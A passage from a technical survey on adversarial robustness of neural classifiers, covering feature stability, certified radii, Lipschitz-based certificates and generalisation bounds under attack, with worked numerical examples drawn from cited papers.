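$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}},$$

apart from a possible change of sign in all the values at once. Here λ₂ and λ₃ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian. If this bound is 0.1, then at least 99% of the points move by no more than the feature's typical size.

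In the simplest example, the data form two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T = 6ε. The feature has one value throughout the first cluster and the opposite value throughout the second. Moving every point by ε cannot join or split the clusters, so the feature doesn't change. If one cluster contains indoor photographs and the other outdoor photographs, with cats and dogs equally common in both, the feature is perfectly stable and has plenty of variance, but no head can use it to distinguish cats from dogs with more than 50% accuracy.

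Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that their features carry information about the labels, and they tested for it on MNIST. They computed 20 spectral features for 11,000 digits and trained a linear head on them. On attacked images, one version of the features did better than an adversarially trained network when the allowed perturbations were large. But the images were designed to fool the network, because attacking the spectral features directly required too much computation. The result shows that the features carry information about the digits, but it is weak evidence that they are robust.

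The construction also limits how stable any other feature can be. If some feature with the same variance moves by at most d under a budget of ε, a spectral feature moves by at most a known multiple of d under a budget of ε/6. So if the spectral feature moves further than that, no such feature exists. The multiple is small only when each point has few neighbours and the gap between the graph's λ₂ and λ₃ is large. Garg and colleagues expect this to require an extremely large dataset in many practical settings, and they regard the result as mainly theoretical.

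*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the stability of a linear feature map depends on the largest singular value of its matrix, while the loss of information depends on the smallest singular value and on the directions that the matrix maps to zero. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it gives (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 5) the same feature. If the class depends on x₂, the feature lacks information that the head needs.

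A classifier can make errors because it is too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes perturbations that change an input's true class but not the classifier's prediction. These errors can occur only beyond ε if every perturbation within ε preserves the true class. But if ε is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier whose prediction stays constant within ε misclassifies some of those images.

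### Rescaled and duplicated features

Dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged. In the earlier example, a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin of 0.3 and class weight vectors √2 apart gave a certified radius of 0.212. After rescaling, the constant is 0.1 and the weight vectors are 14.14 apart, so the radius is still 0.212. But the bound on feature sensitivity at a budget of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If features had to move by less than 0.1 to count as robust, the original network would fail the test and the rescaled one would pass, although both make the same predictions on every input.

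Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) raise this objection to Garg and colleagues' definition in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. It applies when the bound on movement is the only requirement. Ilyas and colleagues also fix the variance, as Garg and colleagues do for their spectral features, and this rules out the rescaling.

Another remedy is to divide the movement by the typical distance between two images in feature space. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) did this for the layers of several image networks. By this measure, the first few layers of AlexNet and a similar older network, VGG, were almost as stable as those of a robustly trained ResNet-50. Yet the predictions of AlexNet and VGG were not much more robust than those of ordinary ResNets. Here the later layers act as the head, and they can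 amplify a small change.

Normalising by typical distance or variance also ignores the label. Suppose one feature is 1 for bright images and −1 for dark ones, regardless of class, and another is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. Two random images are about 1 apart on average. An attack that shifts only the second feature by 0.02 therefore has a normalised effect of about 0.02, but it can reverse every prediction based on that feature.

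Bounds on separate features can also lead to a certified radius that is too large. Let f have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and let the feature vector consist of 100 copies of f. When f changes by t, the vector moves by √100 × t = 10t, so the vector can have a Lipschitz constant of 10. Suppose the head gives each copy a weight of 0.1 in the gap between two classes. The weight vector then has length 1, and the gap is 2 where f(x) = 0.2. Using the single-feature constant of 1 would give a certified radius of 2, but the correct constant of 10 gives 0.2. If f decreases at its maximum rate of 1, the prediction changes just beyond a distance of 0.2.

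Measuring the feature vector in l-infinity gives the same radius of 0.2. The vector's Lipschitz constant is then 1, but the head's weights must be measured in l1, where their norm is 10. In general, k features with constants of 1 form a vector whose l2 constant is at most √k, though it can be much smaller. For example, the coordinates of the input each have a constant of 1, and so does the vector they form.

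### Good correlation on average, failure at many inputs

Suppose a feature f satisfies y·f(x) = 1.4 on half of the inputs and y·f(x) = 0.2 on the other half, with both classes equally common in each half. Then f has mean 0 and variance (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1, as Ilyas and colleagues require. Its sign always matches the label, and its correlation with the label is 0.8.

If an attack can move the feature by up to 0.3 in either direction at every input, the two values of y·f fall to 1.1 and −0.1, and their average is 0.5. The feature is still 0.5-robustly useful, but its sign is wrong on half of the inputs. The large values keep the average positive, and the average does not show how many values are negative.

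The definition can also be too strict. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the robust usefulness of a linear feature $f(x)=a\cdot x$ with unit variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\|a\|_* ,$$

where the star marks the dual norm, as before. Suppose x₁ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label. Let x₂ be independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and set ε = 0.1 in l2. On its own, x₁ has a robust usefulness of 0.8. The mixture 0.8x₁ + 60x₂ also has unit variance, and its usefulness is 0.72. But the attacker can move it by about 6, so its robust usefulness is about −5.3. The definition classes the mixture as a useful non-robust feature, although everything useful in it comes from a robust one.

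Goh called this a flaw in the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures, but argued that these mixtures could not explain the training results that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

### Robust classifiers on unstable features

The converse also fails, since a robust classifier can have unstable features. Let the feature map send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 1000x₂), and let the head output the sign of the first feature. The map has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 because of the second feature, but the head does not use that feature. At x₁ = 0.5, the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5, while the certified radius from the overall Lipschitz constant is 0.5/1000 = 0.0005.

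A head can use unstable features safely if their changes cancel out. For example, if the features are x₁ + 1000x₂ and 1000x₂, a head that subtracts the second from the first recovers x₁ exactly.

Ignoring unstable features may lower accuracy. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) analyses a known model in which one robust feature matches the label with probability p and many other features are individually weak and easy to perturb. A classifier with accuracy 1 − γ on unperturbed data has accuracy of at most $\gamma p/(1-p)$ under attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, while one that reaches 99% by also using the weak features has at most 19% under attack. Both classifiers could have the same feature map, so the difference comes from the head. *Fundamental questions on robustness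 and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar result for models whose loss is linear in the features, where the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the non-robust features that the model uses.

### Limits for every head on a fixed feature map

A head can't restore information that the feature map has lost, although it can ignore a bad feature. Let u and v be inputs from different classes, and suppose an attacker can perturb each of them so that the two perturbed inputs have identical features. Any head then gives both the same label, so it misclassifies at least one. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) use these collisions in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* to find the best result any head could achieve.

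They allow the head to output probabilities. Let $q_u$ be the lowest probability that it gives the correct class of u under any allowed perturbation. Whenever u and v collide,

$$q_u+q_v\le 1 .$$

For a finite set of inputs in two classes, they prove that the only other restriction is that each q lies between 0 and 1. For each combination that satisfies all these restrictions, there is a head that achieves it. In the example with feature values of 1.4 and 0.2, an attack can move both 0.2 and −0.2 to zero, so no head on that feature can have a robust accuracy above 75%. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.15 reaches this limit, because it protects every input with y = 1 and leaves only those with f = −0.2 vulnerable.

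Without a feature map, two inputs collide once the perturbation budget reaches half the distance between them. A linear feature map can lower this threshold to half the length of the part of their difference that the map keeps. For example, (0, 0) and (6, 8) collide at a budget of 5 in input space, but at 3 if the map keeps only the first coordinate. Multiplying that coordinate by 0.001 would make the feature a thousand times as stable, but the inputs would still collide at a budget of 3.

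Bhagoji and colleagues give an example that applies a ReLU to each of two coordinates, a map with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The inputs u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5) are 12.04 apart, so their perturbed versions cannot meet in input space until the budget reaches 6.02. But an attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), each a distance of 5, and the ReLUs then map both to (4, 0). A nearest-prototype head with prototypes at the features of u and v would certify a radius of 4.47 for each. A better head might certify a slightly larger radius, but none can protect both inputs at a budget of 5.

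They also searched for collisions in small networks trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. In fully connected networks, the first linear layer raised the minimum loss that any later head must incur under attack, and the first ReLU layer raised it much more. Narrower layers raised it further. Adversarial training generally helped, though a larger training budget sometimes gave a less robust layer than a smaller one. Every collision the search finds is real, so the results are valid lower bounds on the loss for the images tested. The search can miss collisions, so the true minimum loss may be higher. The bounds don't necessarily apply to unseen images, and the method can't handle attention layers, which many newer networks use.

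Zhu and colleagues derive another limit from mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the input. Let I be the lowest mutual information that an attacker can bring about by moving each input by at most ε. With K equally common classes, every head has an error rate under attack of at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log K}.$$

With ten classes, natural logarithms and I = 1, the error rate is at least 26%. Zhu and colleagues call the drop in mutual information under attack the "vulnerability" of the features. A constant feature has zero vulnerability, but it also has I = 0, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 70% (the actual rate is 90%). With two classes, the formula never gives a positive lower bound on the error rate. High worst-case information does not guarantee robustness either, because the information might be about an image's brightness rather than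 its class.

### Frozen medical encoders

Feature vectors can cause trouble without colliding. In medical imaging, hospitals often reuse one pretrained encoder as a frozen feature map and train only a small head for each diagnosis. Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, prove a limit for heads of this kind. Suppose a positive image (one that shows the finding) and a negative image have unit-length feature vectors with a cosine similarity of c. Suppose also that a head with Lipschitz constant L scores the positive image at least m above its decision threshold and the negative image at least m below it. The scores then differ by at least 2m, while the feature vectors are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so

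$$\frac{m}{L}\le\tfrac12\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

For c = 0.95, the limit on m/L is 0.16. Rescaling the head does not change this limit, because it scales m and L by the same factor. The ratio m/L is also the distance that the features can safely move, and a head could increase that distance for one image only by reducing it for the other. If the encoder's own Lipschitz constant were 5, this argument could not give both images a certified input radius above 0.16/5 = 0.032.

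The limit applies to the normalised margin. A head can correctly separate any two distinct feature vectors, but if they are close together, it must have a small margin or a large Lipschitz constant.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also used 605,443 images to measure how often 22 encoders place positive images near negative ones. They call a positive image discordant if its five nearest negatives are more similar to it on average than its five nearest positives. They drew equal numbers of positive and negative candidates, so features unrelated to the diagnosis would give a rate of 50%. For the 11 encoders tested on chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 46.3%. Linear heads missed 30.1% of the discordant positives and 16.5% of the other positives.

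However, the limit on the margin can be loose even for a discordant image. One discordant X-ray had an average similarity of 0.495 to its nearest negatives and 0.290 to its nearest positives. The similarity of 0.495 caps the normalised margin at about 0.50, far above 0.16. For glaucoma, the median discordance rate was 50%, but linear heads still detected the disease better than chance. The study measured how closely the encoders place images with opposite labels, but it did not test how easily an attacker could exploit this, because it did not attack the classifiers.

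### Conditions that repair the implication

Stable features do give a stable prediction at x if three conditions hold together. The whole feature vector must move by at most s under every allowed perturbation. For every other class j, the gap between the predicted class and j must change by at most $K_j$ times the distance that the features move. And the gap at x must satisfy

$$g_j(x)>K_j\,s .$$

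If the prediction at x is also correct, then x counts towards robust accuracy.

For a linear head, $K_j$ is the distance between the two weight vectors. Suppose an encoder has 512 features and each can move by at most 0.01. The feature vector can then move by at most 0.01 × √512 ≈ 0.226. If the weight vectors are √2 apart, the margin must exceed 0.32. If a direct analysis proves that the feature vector moves by at most 0.05, a margin of 0.071 is enough. Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 makes s ten times smaller and $K_j$ ten times larger, so the required margin does not change.

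The head can also be nonlinear. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU head that identifies the spoken language from a speech encoder's features. If the features move by at most s and each score changes by at most K times that distance, a margin above 2Ks is enough to keep the prediction unchanged, since one score may fall while another rises. This covers perturbations of the features, but covering perturbations of the sound also requires a proven bound on how far they can move the encoder's features.

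These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the classifier with features x₁ and 1000x₂ fails them at any useful budget. Bounding only the feature movement that affects the head fixes this. For a linear head, that movement is the change in $(w_y-w_j)\cdot\phi(x)$. In the example, this change is at most the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius rises from 0.0005 to the true value of 0.5.

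## Proofs about unseen data: from certified inputs to robust generalisation

Extending certificates to unseen inputs requires an assumption about where those inputs come from, usually that they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the existing data. Under that assumption, a certified test set gives a tight guarantee with very little mathematics. Guarantees from the training data alone are much harder to obtain, and most of the known ones for image networks are too weak to rule out an error rate of 100%.

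### Certifying a held-out test set

For a given norm and budget ε, a test image passes if a finished classifier gives it the correct label with a certified radius of at least ε. If n test images are independent, each has the same probability p of passing, independently of the others. A new image would also pass with probability p, so robust accuracy on the population is at least p.

The observed share of passes, p̂, may be higher than p by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is:

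$$P(\hat p-p\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p\ge\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a network has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the square root term in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.012, so robust accuracy on the population is at least 72.0% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial bound is slightly higher, at about 72.5%. With only 1,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality would give 69.3%.

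The same 1.2-point margin holds for every budget ε at once. Each test image has a single certified radius, so one test set produces a whole curve of certified accuracy against ε. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a stronger relative of Hoeffding's, bounds the error across the whole curve. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If 80% of the test images survive an attack, robust accuracy on the population is at most 81.2%, again with 95% confidence.

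These figures hold only if the test images come from the distribution that the classifier will face, so a hospital that buys a new scanner can no longer rely on the old figure. The certificates must also be proofs, which rules out estimates such as CLEVER's. Using randomised smoothing at 99.9% confidence per image weakens the guarantee by up to another 0.1 points.

The researchers must also choose the model without looking at the test set. If they certify 20 networks on the same images and report the best, they have 20 chances to be lucky. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and lowers the guarantee from 72.0% to 71.5%. On a public benchmark the correction is harder, because nobody knows how many earlier design choices depended on the same 10,000 images.

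This argument uses a bound on feature sensitivity only to produce the certificates. The rest is coin-toss statistics and doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. The result applies to one finished network, and we can't use it to explain why training made that network robust or to predict whether the next training run will produce a robust one.

### Turning a margin bound into a robust bound

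Training images cannot serve as independent trials, because training has adjusted the network to them. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network with 96% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. A guarantee from training data has to hold for every network that training could have produced, because the data determine which one it produces.

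For Lipschitz networks, part of this problem reduces to a standard one. Let the score function have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in l2, and write m(x, y) for the margin of input x with correct label y. By the certified-radius formula, the prediction is correct and stays correct whenever the margin exceeds √2Lε, so

$$\text{robust error at }\varepsilon\;\le\;P\big(m(x,y)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon\big).$$

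The right-hand side depends only on unperturbed inputs, so any theorem that bounds how often margins on new data fall below a threshold also bounds robust error, with the threshold raised by √2Lε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the increase is 0.20. With a linear head, the feature map's Lipschitz constant times the largest distance between two class weight vectors can replace √2L.

The standard theorem requires a loss that changes gradually. Choose a number γ > 0 before seeing the data, and let the loss be 1 for margins up to √2Lε, fall in a straight line, and reach 0 at √2Lε + γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

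$$\text{robust error}\le\frac{\#\{i:m(x_i,y_i)\le\sqrt2L\varepsilon+\gamma\}}{n}+2\,\mathfrak R_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The empirical term is the share of the n training images with small margins. Computing it takes one pass through the network per image. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample and is 0.018 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

The complexity term measures how flexible the class is. Let each σᵢ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let ℓ_F be the loss of the score function F. The Rademacher complexity is

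$$\mathfrak R_S=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_F\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_F(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

If the class can always produce a loss of 1 on the images with σᵢ = +1 and a loss of 0 on the others, the complexity is 1/2, which makes the complexity term 1 and the bound useless. If 15% of the training images have margins of at most √2Lε + γ, the bound is 16.8% plus the complexity term, so it is informative only when that term is below 0.83.

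Rescaling the scores gives any network a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its predictions, so requiring L = 1 does not by itself make the complexity small. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with random labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore memorise arbitrary labels, though perhaps only with tiny margins. The Lipschitz constraint helps only if the margin thresholds are large compared with the distances between images of different classes.

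The constant L in the bound must also hold for the whole class. Ordinary training makes this difficult because it usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only as the score gaps grow without limit. Béthune and colleagues prove that L must then grow without limit too, since the images stay the same distance apart. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. One way to handle an L that is not fixed in advance is to apply the bound separately to the classes with L ≤ 1, 2, 4 and so on, splitting δ among them. A network built to have L = 1 does not need this correction.

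### Counting Lipschitz functions

A direct way to bound the complexity is to count how many different functions the class contains at a given resolution η. This count, the covering number, is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within η of one of them at all inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) bounds it for L-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1 on a connected d-dimensional region of diameter D.

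They spread reference points through the region, about η/(8L) apart, and round the function's value at each point to a multiple of η/4. Neighbouring points are so close that the rounded value at one leaves at most five options for the next. The count is therefore roughly 5 to the power of the number of reference points, and there can be as many as (1 + 16LD/η)^d of those. This gives

$$\ln(\text{covering number})\le c_d\left(\frac{1+LD}{\eta}\right)^d,$$

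where $c_d$ depends only on d.

Because of the exponent d, the resulting complexity bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ with the number of training images n, which makes it very weak for images. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, this factor is 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. If the images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the factor would be 0.34.

The attack makes this problem only a little harder. Moving the centre of a ball by some distance moves every point in the ball by the same distance, so the highest and lowest values of an L-Lipschitz function within ε of x are also L-Lipschitz functions of x. For squared loss, More and colleagues use this to show that the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most twice that of the ordinary losses.

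Béthune and colleagues instead use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. In their two-class setting, a 1-Lipschitz function f classifies an input x only if |f(x)| is at least m, so every prediction has a certified radius of at least m. Two points can receive opposite labels only if they are at least 2m apart, and points with this spacing can receive any combination of labels. The VC dimension is therefore the largest number of points that fit into the input space at least 2m apart.

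This number is finite for a bounded input space, except when m = 0. When it is finite, the class is PAC learnable, which means that with enough training examples, training error is close to test error with high probability. The number doesn't depend on the network's size, so Béthune and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be any size without risk of overfitting, if the margin is suitable.

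For images, however, even a margin of 1 would require an impossible amount of data. A volume calculation shows that more than 10^2500 points with a spacing of 2 fit into the cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images. (The paper prints a larger lower bound, but that bound would require balls of radius m to fill the space without gaps. Replacing m with 2m in the formula corrects it.) The paper also proves that the lowest training loss of L-Lipschitz functions converges to their lowest test loss as the training set grows, but the theorem gives no rate.

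#### Algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor's theory of algorithmic robustness avoids counting functions. It divides the space of labelled inputs into K cells before training. Suppose that, for the trained network, the loss of any training example differs by at most τ from the loss of any other example in the same cell. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, training loss and expected loss on new data differ by at most

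$$\tau+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where M is the largest possible loss. Within a cell, new examples behave almost like the training examples. The remaining uncertainty is about what share of the population falls into each cell, which the square root covers.

A Lipschitz constant L gives a value for τ. If all examples in a cell have the same label and are at most a distance a apart, their margins differ by at most √2La, so the loss with slope 1/γ differs by at most √2La/γ. The same holds for the worst-case loss under attack, because it satisfies the same Lipschitz bound as a function of the unperturbed input. L can be the trained network's constant, since only the cells have to be fixed in advance.

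With 50,000 images and M = 1, the square root is below 1 only if K is below about 36,000. If 1,000 cells with a diameter of 0.05 covered the data, a network with L = 1 and γ = 0.5 would have τ = 0.14, and the whole bound would be 0.31. Photographs are much more spread out than that. Cutting every axis of the CIFAR-10 cube in half gives 2^3072 cells, each still 27.7 in diameter.

### Bounds from the weights

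Networks form a much smaller class than all Lipschitz functions, so theorists have tried to bound their complexity through their weight matrices. A well-known example is a 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, compare with their own. Apart from constants and logarithms, and with the loss scaled by the margin γ, it is

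$$\frac{B\prod_j\|W_j\|}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\sum_j\left(\frac{\|W_j\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here B is the greatest length of an input, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of a layer's matrix, and ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of its rows.

A network with 32 layers, each an orthogonal 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, is the best case for the product of singular values, because every singular value is exactly 1. The sum of row lengths is 1,024 for each layer, so the large bracket equals 32^1.5 × 1,024, or about 185,000. Dividing by the square root of 50,000 leaves 829B/γ.

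No choice of margin can bring this bound below 1. Two inputs of length at most B are at most 2B apart. If they belong to different classes and both have a margin of at least γ, they must be at least √2γ apart when the score function is 1-Lipschitz, so γ is at most √2B. The bound is therefore at least 586, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 1 would take about 17 billion training images, ignoring constants and logarithms. The Lipschitz constraint removes the product that would otherwise grow exponentially with depth, but the factor for depth and width remains.

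#### Putting the attack inside the complexity

The reduction through √2Lε requires a known Lipschitz constant. Without one, the bound can use the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which replaces the loss with its maximum over all allowed perturbations. Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh introduced it in 2018. The bound keeps its three terms, but its empirical term now counts training images for which some perturbation lowers the margin to γ or less. PGD may undercount these images, which would invalidate the bound, but a count based on certificates is never too low.

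For a linear classifier with score w·x and labels 1 and −1, an l-infinity attack of size ε can lower y(w·x) by ε times the l1 norm of w. If the class limits the l2 norm of w to W, the l1 norm can be as large as √d·W, and the attack can add up to $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d}/(2\sqrt n)$ to the complexity. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If the class limits the l1 norm to W instead, the factor √d disappears. Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity of linear classifiers is never smaller than the ordinary one, and that under l-infinity attacks it must depend on dimension unless the l1 norm is limited. In their experiments, penalising the l1 norm could reduce the robust generalisation gap.

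The maximum over perturbations complicates proofs for deep networks. Proofs for ordinary complexity work through the network layer by layer and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed. Under attack, the worst perturbation depends on all the layers, so two networks generally have different worst inputs. Earlier work often replaced the true worst-case loss with an easier one. Xiao and colleagues correctly object that this does not bound the robust generalisation gap, but a substitute that is never smaller than the true loss still gives a valid upper bound on robust error. The margin threshold √2Lε provides such a substitute, but a particular attack does not.

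Xiao and colleagues solve the problem by finding one perturbed input at which the two networks can be compared. Let h₁ and h₂ be their losses, and suppose that the worst-case loss of the first is at least as high. Let x̄ be the point where h₁ reaches its maximum within the allowed ball. The maximum of h₂ is at least h₂(x̄), so

$$\max h_1-\max h_2\le h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x).$$

If two networks have similar weights, their outputs at x̄ are similar, and so are their worst-case losses. It is then enough to cover the space of weights. For l2 attacks on a network with l layers and ReLU activations, this gives the bound

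$$\mathfrak R_S\le\frac{48\,(B+\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l}h_jh_{j-1}\ln(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer j and $M_j$ limits its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The paper describes this as the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks.

The bound is a theoretical advance, but its values are enormous. An orthogonal matrix of width 1,024 has a Frobenius norm of 32, although its largest singular value is 1. For the 32-layer network, the product of these norms is 32^32, and the whole bound is about 4 × 10^51 times (B + ε)/γ. Building a network to be 1-Lipschitz barely helps, because the Frobenius norm grows with the number of directions that a layer preserves. The paper's lower bound shows that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity of a class defined by these norms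 is proportional to their product. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are far too large in practice. For their VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the values exceed 10^9.

They use the bound mainly to explain why robust generalisation is difficult. The gap between training and test accuracy for their adversarially trained VGG-19 network was 58.9 percentage points under attack and 26.3 points on unperturbed images. For a network with standard training, the gap on unperturbed images was 10.5 points. Across the VGG networks they compared, the product of weight norms divided by the margin was larger after adversarial training, which fits the larger gap on unperturbed images.

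The increase from 26.3 to 58.9 happens within a single network, so the weights cannot explain it. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the part of the bound that contains ε. But ε appears only in the factor B + ε, which is 3% larger than without an attack when pixel values go up to 1 and the budget is 8/255. Most of the difference between the ordinary and adversarial bounds they compare comes from proving them by different methods.

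### Using the neurons that stay inactive

For any image, many ReLU neurons output zero. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses this sparsity to tighten both the certificate at one input and the bound for unseen data. Its classifiers consist of a feature map followed by a linear head A.

Suppose a neuron has weights w and constant b, and its layer receives the vector t, with w·t + b negative. The neuron cannot become active until t has moved by

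$$\frac{|w\cdot t+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

All neurons in a chosen inactive set stay at zero within the smallest such distance for that set. Deleting their rows from the weight matrix, along with the matching columns in the next layer, therefore leaves the output unchanged. The remaining matrix's largest singular value is never greater than the full matrix's and can be much smaller.

Let r be the input radius within which the chosen neurons stay inactive in every layer, and let l be the product of the largest singular values of the reduced matrices. The certified radius is

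$$\min\left\{r,\;\frac{\text{margin}}{2\,\|A\|\,l}\right\}.$$

For l2, the earlier derivation shows that √2 can replace the 2, which makes the second number 41% larger.

For example, a single layer might have two neurons, one computing x₁ and the other 10x₂ − 5, with the input at (1, 0). The full matrix has a largest singular value of 10, so with ‖A‖ = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.03. The second neuron is inactive at this input and stays inactive within a distance of 5/10 = 0.5. Removing it from the matrix lowers the largest singular value to 1 and raises the radius to 0.3.

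Deleting more neurons lowers l, but it may also lower r, because some of the extra neurons are close to becoming active. Muthukumar and Sulam therefore search over the radius. For each radius, they delete every neuron that provably stays inactive within it and check whether the margin is large enough. For their networks, the reduced constant is typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

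The bound for unseen data applies the same idea to changes in the weights. The proof compares the trained network with a nearby one from a finite cover of the weight space. If a neuron stays inactive when both the weights and the input change slightly, it cannot contribute to the difference between the two networks. To find out how many neurons are this stable, the method needs as many unlabelled images as there are training images. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound adds two terms to the worst-case margin loss on the training data:

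$$\sqrt{\frac{P+\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma n}\prod_k s_k.$$

P, the logarithm of the covering number, grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and $s_k$ bounds the largest singular value of reduced layer k. The budget ε appears only in the term divided by n, whereas earlier bounds divided it by √n.

In the 32-layer orthogonal network, each $s_k$ can be 1 without deleting any neurons. With inputs of length at most 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the second term is about 0.0002, but the first is about 26 because the network has 33.6 million weights. Sparsity therefore improves the term that is already negligible. Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge that their bound is vacuous when a network has far more weights than training examples, and suspect that a different proof method could remove this dependence.

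### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness uses complexity in the opposite direction. They ask how large the Lipschitz constant must be when a model fits noisy training data very closely. Let y be a label with unavoidable noise of variance σ², so that no function can have an expected squared error below σ². Suppose a function fits n training examples with an average squared error of σ² − κ, for some κ > 0. If it belongs to a class with p parameters, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

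$$L\gtrsim\kappa\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the function's output changes smoothly with its parameters and that the parameters are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any Lipschitz function of the inputs is close to its average with very high probability. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property in high dimensions.

The proof combines these assumptions in a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a fixed smooth function is nearly constant across the inputs, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−ndκ²/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about ndκ²/L², which rearranges to the law.

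For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network would need about that many parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1, when typical inputs have length 1. With 33.6 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 2.1, the square root of 154/33.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry.

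The law gives a necessary condition, so although having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, training may still produce a function that is not smooth. The theorem gives no information if the labels contain no noise, since squared error cannot be below zero. L must also be judged relative to the scale of the labels, because dividing the scores by 100 also divides L by 100, but the function then no longer fits the labels.

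Wu, Huang and Zhang proved in 2023 that, without assuming isoperimetry, L must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$ for any distribution on a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the amount of data.

None of these results mentions performance under attack on new data. Bubeck and Sellke described the connection as an open problem, and More and colleagues take it up for squared loss. Their starting point is a comparison of two risks. On new data, the worst-case loss of any function is at least σ², because an attack cannot reduce the noise. On the training data, an attack of size ε can move an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lε. If the average squared training error without an attack is R, the gap between the two worst-case losses is therefore at least

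$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt R+L\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. So a smooth function that has fitted noise must perform worse under attack on new data than on its training data. With L = 3, the lower bound is zero, so a gap is no longer guaranteed.

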